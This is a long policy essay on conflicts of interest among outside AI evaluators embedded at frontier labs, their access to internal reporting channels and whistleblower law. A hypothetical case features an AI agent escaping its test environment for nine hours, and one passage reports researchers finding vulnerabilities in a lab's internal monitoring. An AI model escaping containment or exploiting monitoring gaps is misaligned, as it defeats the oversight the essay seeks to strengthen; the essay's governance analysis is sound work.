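OpenAI, where Apollo Research now has an embedded team, is an obvious potential customer for Apollo's monitoring tools. This gives Apollo a commercial reason to stay friendly with OpenAI, but also a reason to find OpenAI's existing monitoring inadequate, since that would help Apollo sell its tools. Apollo has complained publicly about access, which suggests that wanting to stay friendly has not kept it from speaking out. Apollo could reduce both conflicts by keeping its sales staff away from the pilot and agreeing not to sell monitoring tools to OpenAI for a year afterwards.

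Goodfire also has reasons to lean for or against OpenAI. Anthropic invested in its Series A funding round in April 2025, and Goodfire now works inside OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still has it. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes OpenAI something close to a client. The two interests don't simply cancel out, so readers have reason to consider the client relationship when a finding favours OpenAI and the investment when it doesn't.

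Goodfire has also reportedly attracted interest from potential buyers. A possible sale to OpenAI or one of its competitors would matter more than either of the other ties, because the founders' personal fortunes could depend on that company's opinion of them. Goodfire should disclose any talks about such a sale that overlap with an assessment.

Accenture's conflict is the hardest to remedy. Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluations and is also its business partner. In December 2025 they announced a joint business group and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's sales to its own clients. Recusal doesn't help when the whole firm has the interest. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the evaluation, but the same shareholders own both. Because of conflicts like this, American law has barred accounting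 firms since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. Accenture may still be good at attacking models and testing safeguards, where others can repeat its results. For questions that require judgement, such as whether a risk is acceptable, Anthropic would do better to use another evaluator.

### Gyges's case against METR

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers flatly that it is not. The essay appeared in September, soon after Dario Amodei named METR as an example of an embedded evaluator and compared the role with bank supervision. Its four arguments concern personal ties, staff numbers, money and authority.

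Gyges considers the personal ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges praises the disclosure for its candour but thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges believes METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic under accountants' rules. Gyges also contrasts METR's staff, who "would mostly be hanging out with their friends", with bank supervisors, who work for the government and can get people into serious trouble.

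Gyges's second argument is that METR is too small even to record what Anthropic does. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, few of whom work directly on evaluations, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges counts the free tokens as payment in kind, worth millions of dollars. The essay also describes funding links between METR and people with ties to Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, once funded the organisation that METR came from. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR has mostly cut its tie to Coefficient Giving, but its recent funding included $10 million from a RAND Corporation programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but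 admits to having no proof.

Last, Anthropic can remove METR at any time. Gyges thinks that Anthropic could have given a real auditor enforceable powers, and that an arrangement a company can opt out of is not regulation.

The argument about authority is the strongest, and it still applies under METR's later terms, which gave METR no power to require a change. The argument about numbers is weaker, because although six people certainly can't supervise everything at Anthropic, a few can still find important faults. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring and found a number of new vulnerabilities.

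The argument about money is partly sound, since the tokens are a real benefit but the RAND story is guesswork. Gyges describes METR's staff as drawing non-profit salaries, but METR advertises base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Its founder, Beth Barnes, explained that METR has to compete directly with the companies for researchers, and that their soaring pay makes this harder. A high base salary makes a company's job offer less tempting, though it doesn't match shares in a company whose value is rising fast.

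The personal ties are the hardest to judge from outside, because METR's disclosure omits who knows whom and how well. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts in public. METR could easily afford this, and the review would replace a general statement about social ties with findings about the people who worked on each report.

### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of METR can argue that few people can do this work and that most of them know one another. Barnes's account supports this, since METR recruits people who might otherwise work at frontier AI companies. A rule excluding everyone with a friend or former colleague at Anthropic might leave nobody who could understand its training records. A shortage of experts is a better reason to tolerate distant ties than close ones. It doesn't justify having somebody in job talks with a company help to assess it,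 unless nobody else could do that part, and it doesn't require evaluators to share an office building with the company's staff.

A second reply is that the evaluators disclose their ties. Much of the case against METR does come from its own publications, including the job talks, the tokens and the social ties, which suggests that it isn't trying to hide its conflicts. However, disclosing a tie doesn't remove it, and readers can't tell how complete the disclosures are.

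The critics have also shown association but not bias, and METR's record somewhat weakens their case. METR published critical reviews of one Anthropic risk report in May 2026 and another in November, which friends doing each other favours would not normally do.

In both reviews, though, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low. An evaluator can be strict about a company's reasoning and still share its assumptions. This may be the more likely effect of a small community, where people on both sides worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Recusing individuals wouldn't help much with that, but an evaluator from a different background might, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's plan to use several evaluators.

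### Experiments on auditors' judgement

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for the way a conflict of interest can sway honest professionals. On their theory, accountants rarely decide to lie for a client. Small pressures build up over years, and the accountants don't notice how far their judgement has shifted.

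Most of the experimental evidence comes from related papers. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which students estimated the value of a fictional company. All of them read the same information, but some played the seller, some the buyer, and others an auditor for one side. The researchers then asked the auditors for their private opinion of the company's value, and paid them more the closer they came to an estimate by impartial experts. Auditors who had worked for the seller still gave values about 30% higher on average than those who had worked for the buyer.

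The same article reported that professionals did no better. In its study, 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were judging had hired them, and half that a different company had. The first group were on average 30% more likely to find that the accounts followed the rules, even though the client was imaginary and no money changed hands. If the second group had approved 50 of every 100 cases, the first would have approved about 65.

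*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's private judgements stayed close to their biased public ones even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The participants seem to have believed what they said. If so, evaluators could sincerely deny that a friendship or a job offer has affected them, so asking them won't reveal much.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make its effects worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who could see it better. Advisers paid for their partners' accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Advisers paid when their partners guessed high suggested about $20 if their partners didn't know about the payment and about $24 if they did. The partners allowed for the bias, but not enough.

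More encouragingly, *An Experimental Investigation of Self-Serving Biases in an Auditing Trust Game* (King, 2002) found that a strong sense of belonging to a group of auditors could neutralise this kind of bias. This suggests loyalty to fellow evaluators may protect against bias from friendships at the company. It is also a reason to worry about an embedded team that spends all its time with the company's staff.

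These findings apply only partly to AI evaluators. The accounting experiments concern people who work for a client, and METR takes no fee, so the 30% figures fit Accenture better. The experiments didn't measure the effect of free tokens, a shared office or hope of further access. They were also short and mostly used invented cases, although a field experiment in India found that changing who paid environmental auditors changed what they reported. An evaluator's donors and colleagues may also reward alarming findings, a pressure that accountants seldom face.

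Bias can most affect an evaluator's conclusions when the evidence is ambiguous, and evidence about frontier AI is often more ambiguous than a company's financial accounts. METR's range for the speedup at Anthropic was so wide that an evaluator could have chosen a figure near either end without saying anything it knew to be false, whereas a capture-the-flag score leaves much less room for judgment.

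An evaluator can limit the effect of a conflict of interest by deciding before it sees the data what result would count as worrying, and by publishing that decision. When an exercise covers several companies, as the *Frontier Risk Report* did, a second team could also rate the ambiguous evidence with the companies' names removed. Hiding the name is harder when the exercise covers only one company, because everyone knows whose records they are reading, so the second opinion should then come from someone with no ties to that company.

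## Whether an evaluator's staff can use the company's internal reporting channel

An evaluator's staff may find something too urgent to wait for the evaluator's report. Frontier AI companies have internal reporting channels for such cases, and California law now requires large developers to offer some of their employees an anonymous one. An evaluator's staff can probably use the channels at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is less clear whether the companies' promises not to retaliate cover them, particularly if they work for a non-profit that the companies do not pay.

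A person may be able to send a report without being protected from punishment for it. OpenAI gives the web address of its hotline in a public document, so a stranger could probably submit a report. To protect that person, OpenAI would also have to promise not to punish them, and the promise would have to cover the kinds of punishment OpenAI could inflict on them.

### What the companies have published

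OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) covers employees, agents, interns, the "extended workforce" and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". They may report misconduct, defined as conduct that breaks the law or company policy or endangers health and safety at work. They may also report AI safety concerns, including any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. The company's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports, spoken or written, and OpenAI says it cannot see data that would identify the sender. The policy "strictly prohibits Retaliation against anyone who raises concerns in good faith".

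OpenAI's web page introducing the policy describes the Integrity Line as a service for "OpenAI employees". The policy should carry more weight than the page, but an evaluator who read only the page would conclude that the line was closed to outsiders.

Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025, covering suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing catastrophic risks. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, reviewed the whistleblowing policy the same month. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) quotes Anthropic's statement that the policy is "specifically written for Anthropic employees and Board members", but notes that the people who may use the channel "seem to include" research partners and evaluation organisations. AIWI planned to ask Anthropic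 for the exact scope.

Reports at Anthropic can be anonymous and go to the responsible scaling officer, or to the president if they concern that officer. Anthropic treats making these reports as legally protected from retaliation, although AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant. Other policies, unpublished at the time, covered other kinds of misconduct.

Outsiders have other ways to reach Anthropic. Its page about voluntary commitments lists a form for reporting security vulnerabilities, bug bounty programmes and an email address for safety issues. The page describes the whistleblowing policy separately, as a policy for employees. The security form is suitable for reporting that a model's safeguards have failed, but not for reporting that a manager has hidden the failure.

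For the other companies, the best evidence is a late 2025 survey in which the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked which groups their policies protect from retaliation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear to have ticked all six options, including "AI research collaborators and academic partners" and "suppliers and vendors with access to company systems". OpenAI, answering before it revised its policy, appears to have ticked only current employees and contractors. These answers are useful, but a METR employee could hardly hold Anthropic to its answer, because the company gave it to the Future of Life Institute and not to her.

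Google DeepMind told the Institute that Google's code of conduct is public and that several internal policies also cover whistleblowing. It said people could report anonymously, but contractors had fewer channels than employees. It gave the strongest answers on procedure in the survey, and appears to promise an outcome within 90 days and a right to go to regulators if it misses its deadlines. In Fortune (2025), Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an example of progress. A month later, AIWI still counted Google DeepMind among the companies that had not published their policies. Both could be right, since the general code is public and the detailed policies apparently are not.

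xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, told the Institute that it had a non-public policy covering only violations of law. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the sender's identity. The policy explicitly prohibited none of the seven forms of retaliation that the Institute listed, and xAI seems not to have answered the question about who was protected. Nor did it respond to the survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

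Meta was the only American company that did not respond in 2025. In January 2026, AIWI counted it among the companies without a published whistleblowing policy. Transformer asked Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, for *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* whether they would publish one for AI, and neither replied. Microsoft does not appear in the 2025 answers or in AIWI's ratings. Meta and Microsoft have general codes of conduct, but it is unclear whether these would protect an outside evaluator who reported a concern about AI safety. An evaluator at either company should get a written answer on this before starting work.

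### Where each wording leaves an outside evaluator

The table sorts people by their relationship to the company. It leaves out xAI, Meta and Microsoft because it is unclear how they would treat the last two groups.

| Status | OpenAI, under its 2026 policy | Anthropic, from AIWI's review and the survey | Google DeepMind, from the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | May report; protected | May report; protected | May report; protected |
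| Individual contractor | May report; protected | Probably may report; listed as protected | May report through fewer channels; listed as protected |
| Employee of a firm under contract | May report, in some cases to the firm first; protected as an individual | Probably may report; protection likely if the firm counts as a vendor | Probably may report; protection likely if the firm counts as a vendor |
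| Employee of an unpaid non-profit with an access agreement | Unclear whether she is "providing services" | Seems able to report; protection likely if she counts as a research collaborator | Unclear, unless she counts as a research collaborator |

Staff of a paid firm can more easily argue that the channel is open to them. Accenture's evaluators at Anthropic work for a supplier with access to company systems, and at OpenAI such people would clearly be "providing services". However, OpenAI asks its extended workforce to go to their own employer first if a concern doesn't involve OpenAI employees and is not an emergency. The employer then passes it on "as appropriate". A firm that hopes for more work from OpenAI may decide that passing the concern on isn't appropriate.

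Transluce's staff are in a more awkward position. OpenAI pays for the computing in their pilot but does not pay Transluce. The staff could argue that a free evaluation is still a service, especially as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full findings. That reading is reasonable, but Transluce tells the public it is independent of OpenAI and may not want to claim that it works for OpenAI when it needs protection. The ban on retaliation against "anyone" might cover the staff anyway, or OpenAI might take "anyone" to mean anyone within the policy's scope.

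METR's staff at Anthropic have a slightly better claim to use the internal channel, because AIWI read Anthropic's policy as including evaluation organisations. But the channel only covers breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If a METR employee saw evidence of fraud or another unrelated breach of the law, she would have to find out whether one of Anthropic's other policies covered her.

The policy may give little protection even to an evaluator it clearly covers. OpenAI defines retaliation as "any adverse action taken against you", and its examples include dismissal, demotion, reduced responsibilities, harassment and isolation. Removing her from the office because she reported a concern would probably count, but letting her employer's access agreement expire might not, because the company would be acting against her employer rather than her. The Future of Life Institute's list of seven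 kinds of retaliation also omits action against a person's employer. The nearest item is "exclusion from meetings or information", which Google DeepMind appears to have said it prohibits.

OpenAI's appendix for the European Union goes further and, where EU law requires it, extends protection to suppliers, subcontractors and "legal entities owned by or connected to the reporting person". An evaluator's employer could plausibly be one of those entities. The appendix applies only in EU countries where OpenAI has at least 50 employees, so it probably wouldn't protect a team working in San Francisco.

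### A worked case: the misreported incident

Suppose Maya is embedded at a frontier AI company under an unpaid access agreement between the company and her employer, a non-profit. In June, one of the company's agents got out of its test environment. The company said publicly that staff stopped it after 20 minutes. While sampling monitoring records for another study, Maya finds entries suggesting that the agent ran for more than nine hours.

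She may be mistaken. There may have been two incidents, or one server may have recorded Tokyo time and another universal time, nine hours behind. She should first note exactly which records she saw and when, in a form her agreement allows her to keep. She then has five options inside the arrangement.

| Route | Who learns Maya's name | Who investigates | Risk to the organisation's access |
|---|---|---|---|
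| Company contact | The contact, and probably the team behind the public account | Nobody formally; the contact asks colleagues | Low if the cause is innocent, higher if the contact was involved |
| Internal channel | Compliance staff, or nobody if she reports anonymously and they can't guess | The company | Moderate, because she has made a formal allegation |
| Board | The directors she approaches and perhaps their support staff | The board, or people it appoints | Moderate, because managers may resent being bypassed |
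| Her own management | Her managers | Her managers, as far as their access allows | None until they approach the company |
| Published report | The report need not name her, but the company can probably guess | Journalists, outside researchers and perhaps regulators | Highest, because the embarrassment is public |

If the cause is a time-zone error, Maya could settle the matter in an afternoon by asking the company contact which clock the server used. She can ask this without accusing anybody. But if the contact helped write the public account, her question would warn the people responsible and give them time to prepare an explanation or change the records.

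The wording of Maya's report may determine who handles it. At OpenAI, an investigation team looks into credible allegations that somebody broke the law or company policy. An AI safety concern goes to the compliance team, which consults experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation. So if Maya believes that someone knowingly published a false account, she should say so explicitly and name the law or policy it might breach. If she writes only that monitoring seems weak, OpenAI may treat her report as a disagreement about safety.

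A false public account might not count as misconduct at OpenAI. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of five categories of concern their policies explicitly covered, Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five and OpenAI ticked four. OpenAI left out the category for misleading communications about AI capabilities to outsiders, including evaluators, or gaps between a company's public claims and its internal practices. Its revised policy doesn't list that category either, so Maya would have to show that the false account broke a law or another company policy.

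At Anthropic, an internal report about the Responsible Scaling Policy would go to the responsible scaling officer. When AIWI reviewed the policy in December 2025, that officer was Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's co-founders. An evaluator might hesitate to tell a co-founder that the company had published a false account.

Reporting anonymously would give Maya only limited protection. Suppose 15 people could open the June records, but the company's logs show that only three did so that week. Even if the hotline conceals her identity, anyone who compares her report with the logs could narrow the search to three people. Those logs probably exist, because she works on a company laptop.

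In 2025 OpenAI told the Institute that whistleblowers could report to a board member or board committee. The policy it published two months later doesn't include the board in its examples of where to report. The compliance team decides whether to involve the Audit Committee or the Safety and Security Committee. If Maya worked for Transluce, she could use Transluce's direct route to the Safety and Security Committee to complain that managers had refused her the June records, but perhaps not to allege that they had lied about June.

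Maya can take the matter to her own managers, who can compare her notes with what their other staff have seen and raise it with the company in the organisation's name, so that she doesn't face the company alone. She first needs to check that the access agreement lets her tell them, because OpenAI lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as a kind of misconduct. Her managers also want the agreement renewed, so if they decide to drop the matter, they should write down why, in case somebody later asks whether they did so to keep their access.

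What Maya's organisation could publish depends on the company. The Ukrainian reporter Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes Anthropic as saying it can require METR to redact only narrow categories of information agreed in advance. METR may assess incidents as well as risks, and tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified. So METR could probably report that the public account was wrong.

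Apollo could probably do the same at OpenAI, because Maya's evidence comes from records and needs no formal confirmation from the company. But OpenAI could ask Apollo to leave out the records themselves. Transluce might be unable to mention the matter if the agent ran on an internal-only model.

Maya should probably go to her own managers first, then ask the contact a neutral question and set a deadline of a few days. If the answer doesn't explain the records, her organisation should submit a signed report through the internal channel, ask for it to reach the board, and describe both the discrepancy and the company's response in its published report. She should skip the question if the contact may be involved or someone may delete the records. She could also go to a public authority, though her protection for doing so depends on the law.

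### The case for opening the channel

A company that lets evaluators use its internal reporting channel can correct mistakes sooner. Apollo's work at OpenAI lasts four months, and a wrong statement about an incident could mislead customers and governments for most of that time if Apollo had to wait for its report to point out the error. An evaluator might also hesitate to publish a suspicion it doesn't fully understand, but OpenAI's policy asks people to report internally even when they aren't sure that what they saw was misconduct.

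The channel also creates a record, which a conversation with a friendly contact does not. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. An acknowledgement would make it hard for the company to claim later that nobody had told it, and would help an evaluator who lost access soon afterwards show that the report came first.

A formal report may also reach the board when an informal one would not. OpenAI's compliance staff can pass a safety concern to senior leadership, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The evaluator can't make them pass it on, but a director who later asks whether anyone raised the problem should be able to find the report.

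Some evidence suggests that companies benefit too. AIWI's *AI Companies*, an open call to the industry, cites a George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies that received more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. This doesn't prove that the reports prevented trouble, because a well-run company may both encourage reports and break fewer rules. But it does suggest that executives should worry more when a hotline receives few reports than when it receives many.

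### The case against relying on it

The main objection is that the company investigates itself. At OpenAI, an investigator takes the findings of a misconduct case to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome". OpenAI does check for conflicts of interest before assigning a case. But AIWI, which reviewed the new policy within weeks in *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), could not tell how independent the compliance team was of the legal department, human resources and senior executives. It also found no right of appeal and no separate process for complaints about senior leaders, who could well be involved in a false statement about a serious incident.

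The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest and need not tell the government what they learn.

AIWI also cites figures suggesting that reporting internally is dangerous for the person who does it. In 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, the person had reported internally first. But so had about three quarters of the whistleblowers who succeeded at the SEC in 2021, so people who reported internally would make up most retaliation cases even if doing so added no risk. The two figures describe different groups, so they can't be used to calculate the added risk. Some added risk still seems likely, because a company can't punish a person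 it doesn't know about.

Secrecy is the most important objection for an evaluator, whose work depends on what it can publish. Once a company's lawyers take over an investigation, communications about it may become privileged, which lets the company refuse to disclose them. AIWI noted that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming privilege over reports and investigations. According to Сизов, the information that METR must redact at Anthropic's request includes privileged material, customer data and details of model architecture.

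Maya found the nine-hour gap in ordinary monitoring records, which she might be free to describe. If a company lawyer later told her how the false figure came about, she might have to leave that explanation out of her report. The company might also ask her organisation to say nothing until the investigation ended, and by then the organisation's access might have expired.

How companies have treated their own staff also matters. In a companion review, the Future of Life Institute (2025) described OpenAI's disputes with employees over non-disparagement clauses and threats to claw back equity, and Google's repeated conflicts with staff who raised ethical or scientific objections. The Institute knew of no publicly reported retaliation at OpenAI between its summer 2025 index and November 2025. This is mildly encouraging, though successful retaliation may never become public.

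Companies should open their internal reporting channels to evaluators' staff, because the main dangers come from relying on a channel rather than having one. An evaluator should use the channel to get a problem fixed and to prove that it raised it. It should also keep its own dated account of what it knew before reporting, and it shouldn't agree to drop a finding from its report because the company is investigating.

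### The campaign for published policies and usage figures

AIWI began its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees, legal experts and academics. OpenAI was then the only major AI company with a published whistleblowing policy. It had released the policy in October 2024, a few months after insiders complained that its non-disclosure agreements seemed to require them to get permission before speaking to regulators.

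The campaign makes two demands of companies. The first, which AIWI calls Level 1 and regards as the minimum, is to publish the policy, including whom it protects, how investigations work and whether people can enforce their rights under it. The second, Level 2, is to also publish evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, the share sent anonymously, complaints of retaliation and the proportion of people who left after making a report.

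AIWI argues that insiders can't use a reporting system they don't know about. A large share of the current and former staff and contractors it interviewed from frontier AI companies did not know of their company's system or did not understand it. An evaluator could also share the fear of one respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey, who expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

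AIWI also points out that these policies contain no trade secrets and that companies in other industries publish theirs. Some companies also publish usage figures. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company had sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign. He would not name the company while AIWI was still trying to work with it.

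Anthropic published its partial policy five months after the campaign began, and Koch was pleased that no scandal or regulator had forced it to. OpenAI replaced its three-page policy with a 13-page one in January 2026. AIWI had sent OpenAI a critique of the old version, and judged that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. OpenAI told AIWI that the revision was already under way when the critique arrived, so the campaign may not deserve much credit for it. In late January, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their policies.

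Companies have made slower progress on publishing usage figures. AIWI rated no company at Level 2, and its review of OpenAI's new policy found no commitment to publish them. Anthropic has promised to check compliance with its policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, but AIWI did not know what Anthropic would measure or whether it would publish the results.

According to AIWI, when METR reviewed Anthropic's work under the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic informally told METR how people had used its internal reporting channel. Anthropic could publish the same figures and count reports by employees separately from those by contractors and evaluators. Evaluators could then see whether anyone in their position had used the channel. Because there are only a few embedded teams, the company would have to combine several years' figures to avoid identifying the person who did.

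## What whistleblower law offers an evaluator's staff

If Maya doubts that the company will correct its account, she can take the nine-hour discrepancy to a public authority. Whether the law protects her depends heavily on where she works. As of December 2026, no American law clearly protects an outside evaluator's staff from the company they evaluate. EU law probably does, and British law might in some arrangements.

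### Why employment law misses the evaluated company

Most whistleblower statutes are employment laws. They forbid employers from punishing workers for reporting wrongdoing, and they let workers sue to recover their jobs or lost pay. Maya's employer is the non-profit that sent her, so these laws usually don't restrain the company. If the company ends the non-profit's access, the non-profit bears most of the loss, and few of these statutes treat an organisation as a whistleblower.

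Maya therefore needs to know her legal position with both the company and her own managers. Ordinary employment law can help if her managers discipline her for endangering the access agreement.

### California

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, matters most now because OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco. It applies to frontier developers, defined as anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers may not retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law's transparency rules, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

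SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Read literally, this describes an embedded evaluator fairly well. She is an employee whose job is to assess risk, and the definition doesn't require that the frontier developer employ her. The law also requires courts to interpret it liberally.

The bill's history suggests a narrower reading. The July 2025 draft protected contractors as well as employees, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). A separate clause covered organisations that help a developer assess catastrophic risk. It would have barred developers from using contracts to stop those organisations or their staff from reporting to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or the developer itself. By September, legislators had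 narrowed the bill to meet opposition, and the committee's second *SB 53* analysis (2025) lists "removal of contractors from whistleblower protections" among the changes. The enacted law has no clause on outside organisations either. A judge would probably infer that the legislature had considered evaluators and left them out.

Even the July clause, as the committee summarised it, would only have banned gagging evaluators. It would not have banned retaliating against them.

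Maya may have another route if the AI company counts as one of her employers. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers to review their contractors' practices because California defines "employee" broadly and can hold two organisations jointly responsible for one worker. Maya would have to show that the company had real control over her working conditions, which is harder the more independent an evaluator is. The company supplies her desk and laptop, but her non-profit hires her, pays her and decides what she studies.

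Maya has a better claim against her own employer. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which SB 53 leaves intact, forbids employers from retaliating against an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law. The committee's summary of that section does not limit it to violations by the employer. However, the section protects only reports to certain recipients, chiefly government agencies and people with authority over the employee. The evaluated company's compliance officer may be neither, so Maya could be safer telling the Attorney General than the company.

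### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), has no whistleblower section. Any member of the public, including an evaluator, will be able to report a critical safety incident to a new state office, which may review the report but does not have to. The Act doesn't protect an evaluator who makes a report, and it rules out private lawsuits over violations. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that the office will also have wide powers to make rules. Those powers concern reporting and publication, so they probably don't extend to a ban on retaliation.

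New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of its Labor Law, covers employees and individual contractors. But it protects them for reporting their own employer's practices, while people who work for an evaluator report on another organisation's.

Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also takes effect on 1 January. It copies California's definition of a covered employee, which leaves the same doubt about whose employee the person must be. It is harder to enforce, because retaliation is not among the violations for which the Attorney General can seek fines and the Act creates no private right to sue. The Act requires independent auditors from 2028 but does not expressly protect them as whistleblowers.

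SB 315 also adds a more useful sentence to the state's general Whistleblower Act. Most of that Act protects reports about an "activity, policy, or practice of the employer". The new sentence forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee for disclosing in good faith "any violation" of the AI law. It doesn't specify who must have committed the violation or whom the employee must tell. As written, it would bar a Chicago evaluator from punishing an employee who reported an AI company's violation to the state, the company itself or a newspaper. Courts may read it more narrowly.

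An embedded evaluator in Illinois might count as the AI company's employee. The Whistleblower Act (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 174/5*) defines an employee as anyone an employer permits to work, unless three conditions all hold: the person is free from the employer's control, does work that is outside its usual business or away from its premises, and has an independently established trade or business. An evaluator who sits in the company's office and does much the same work as its safety team may fail the second condition. But the test looks designed for freelancers, and a court could decide that her non-profit, not the AI company, permits her to work.

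The state laws may not survive unchanged. An executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that go beyond a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

### The federal bill

Six U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. According to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025), the bill would protect current and former AI employees who disclose violations of law, or failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security. Employees could complain to the Labor Department and sue in federal court if the department did not act. They could win reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights,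 according to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate committee responsible for labour on the day its sponsors introduced it, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). On 3 August 2026, the only enacted law in Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) was the unrelated TAKE IT DOWN Act. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to start again. If they do, evaluators should ask them to name third-party assessors in the definitions, because reinstatement and back pay suit employees but would do little for an organisation that had lost its access.

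### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work. Its list of protected people includes those who work under the supervision and direction of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. Accenture's staff would clearly fit that description. The staff of an unpaid non-profit probably would be protected too, because the list is a minimum and protection depends on having got the information through work.

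The Directive applies only to certain fields of EU law, and since 2 August 2026 these have included the AI Act. Before then, an evaluator had to connect her report to another field, such as product safety or data protection. Each member state implements the Directive through its own laws, so the details differ between countries.

British law protects "workers" under the Employment Rights Act 1996. The term can include someone supplied by one organisation to work for another, and an organisation that substantially determines the terms of that person's work can count as the employer. An embedded evaluator could argue that the AI company determines her terms through its rules on access, equipment and whom she may talk to. As in California, this argument would weaken her claim to be independent of the company.

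The British Act has one clear advantage for evaluators, because it bars employers from punishing a worker who reports to the organisation whose conduct worries her, even if that organisation doesn't employ her. Maya has no such assurance in California.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom | Must the company open its internal channel to an evaluator's staff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
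| California, SB 53 | Covered employees, probably only the developer's own | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of the transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague who can investigate | No. Large developers must offer an anonymous one to covered employees |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nobody | Anyone may report a critical safety incident, without protection | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | No |
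| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Covered employees; also employees generally, against their own employer | As in California; for employees generally, any violation of the AI law | As in California, plus the state's emergency agency; no recipient named for employees generally | No. Same rule as California |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, the self-employed, volunteers, and staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, now including the AI Act | The company, public authorities and, under conditions, the public | No. Companies with 50 or more workers need a channel for their own workers and may open it to others |
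| UK, Employment Rights Act | Workers, including some supplied by another organisation | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, dangers to health and safety, and cover-ups | Employer, the organisation responsible, named regulators; others under stricter conditions | No |
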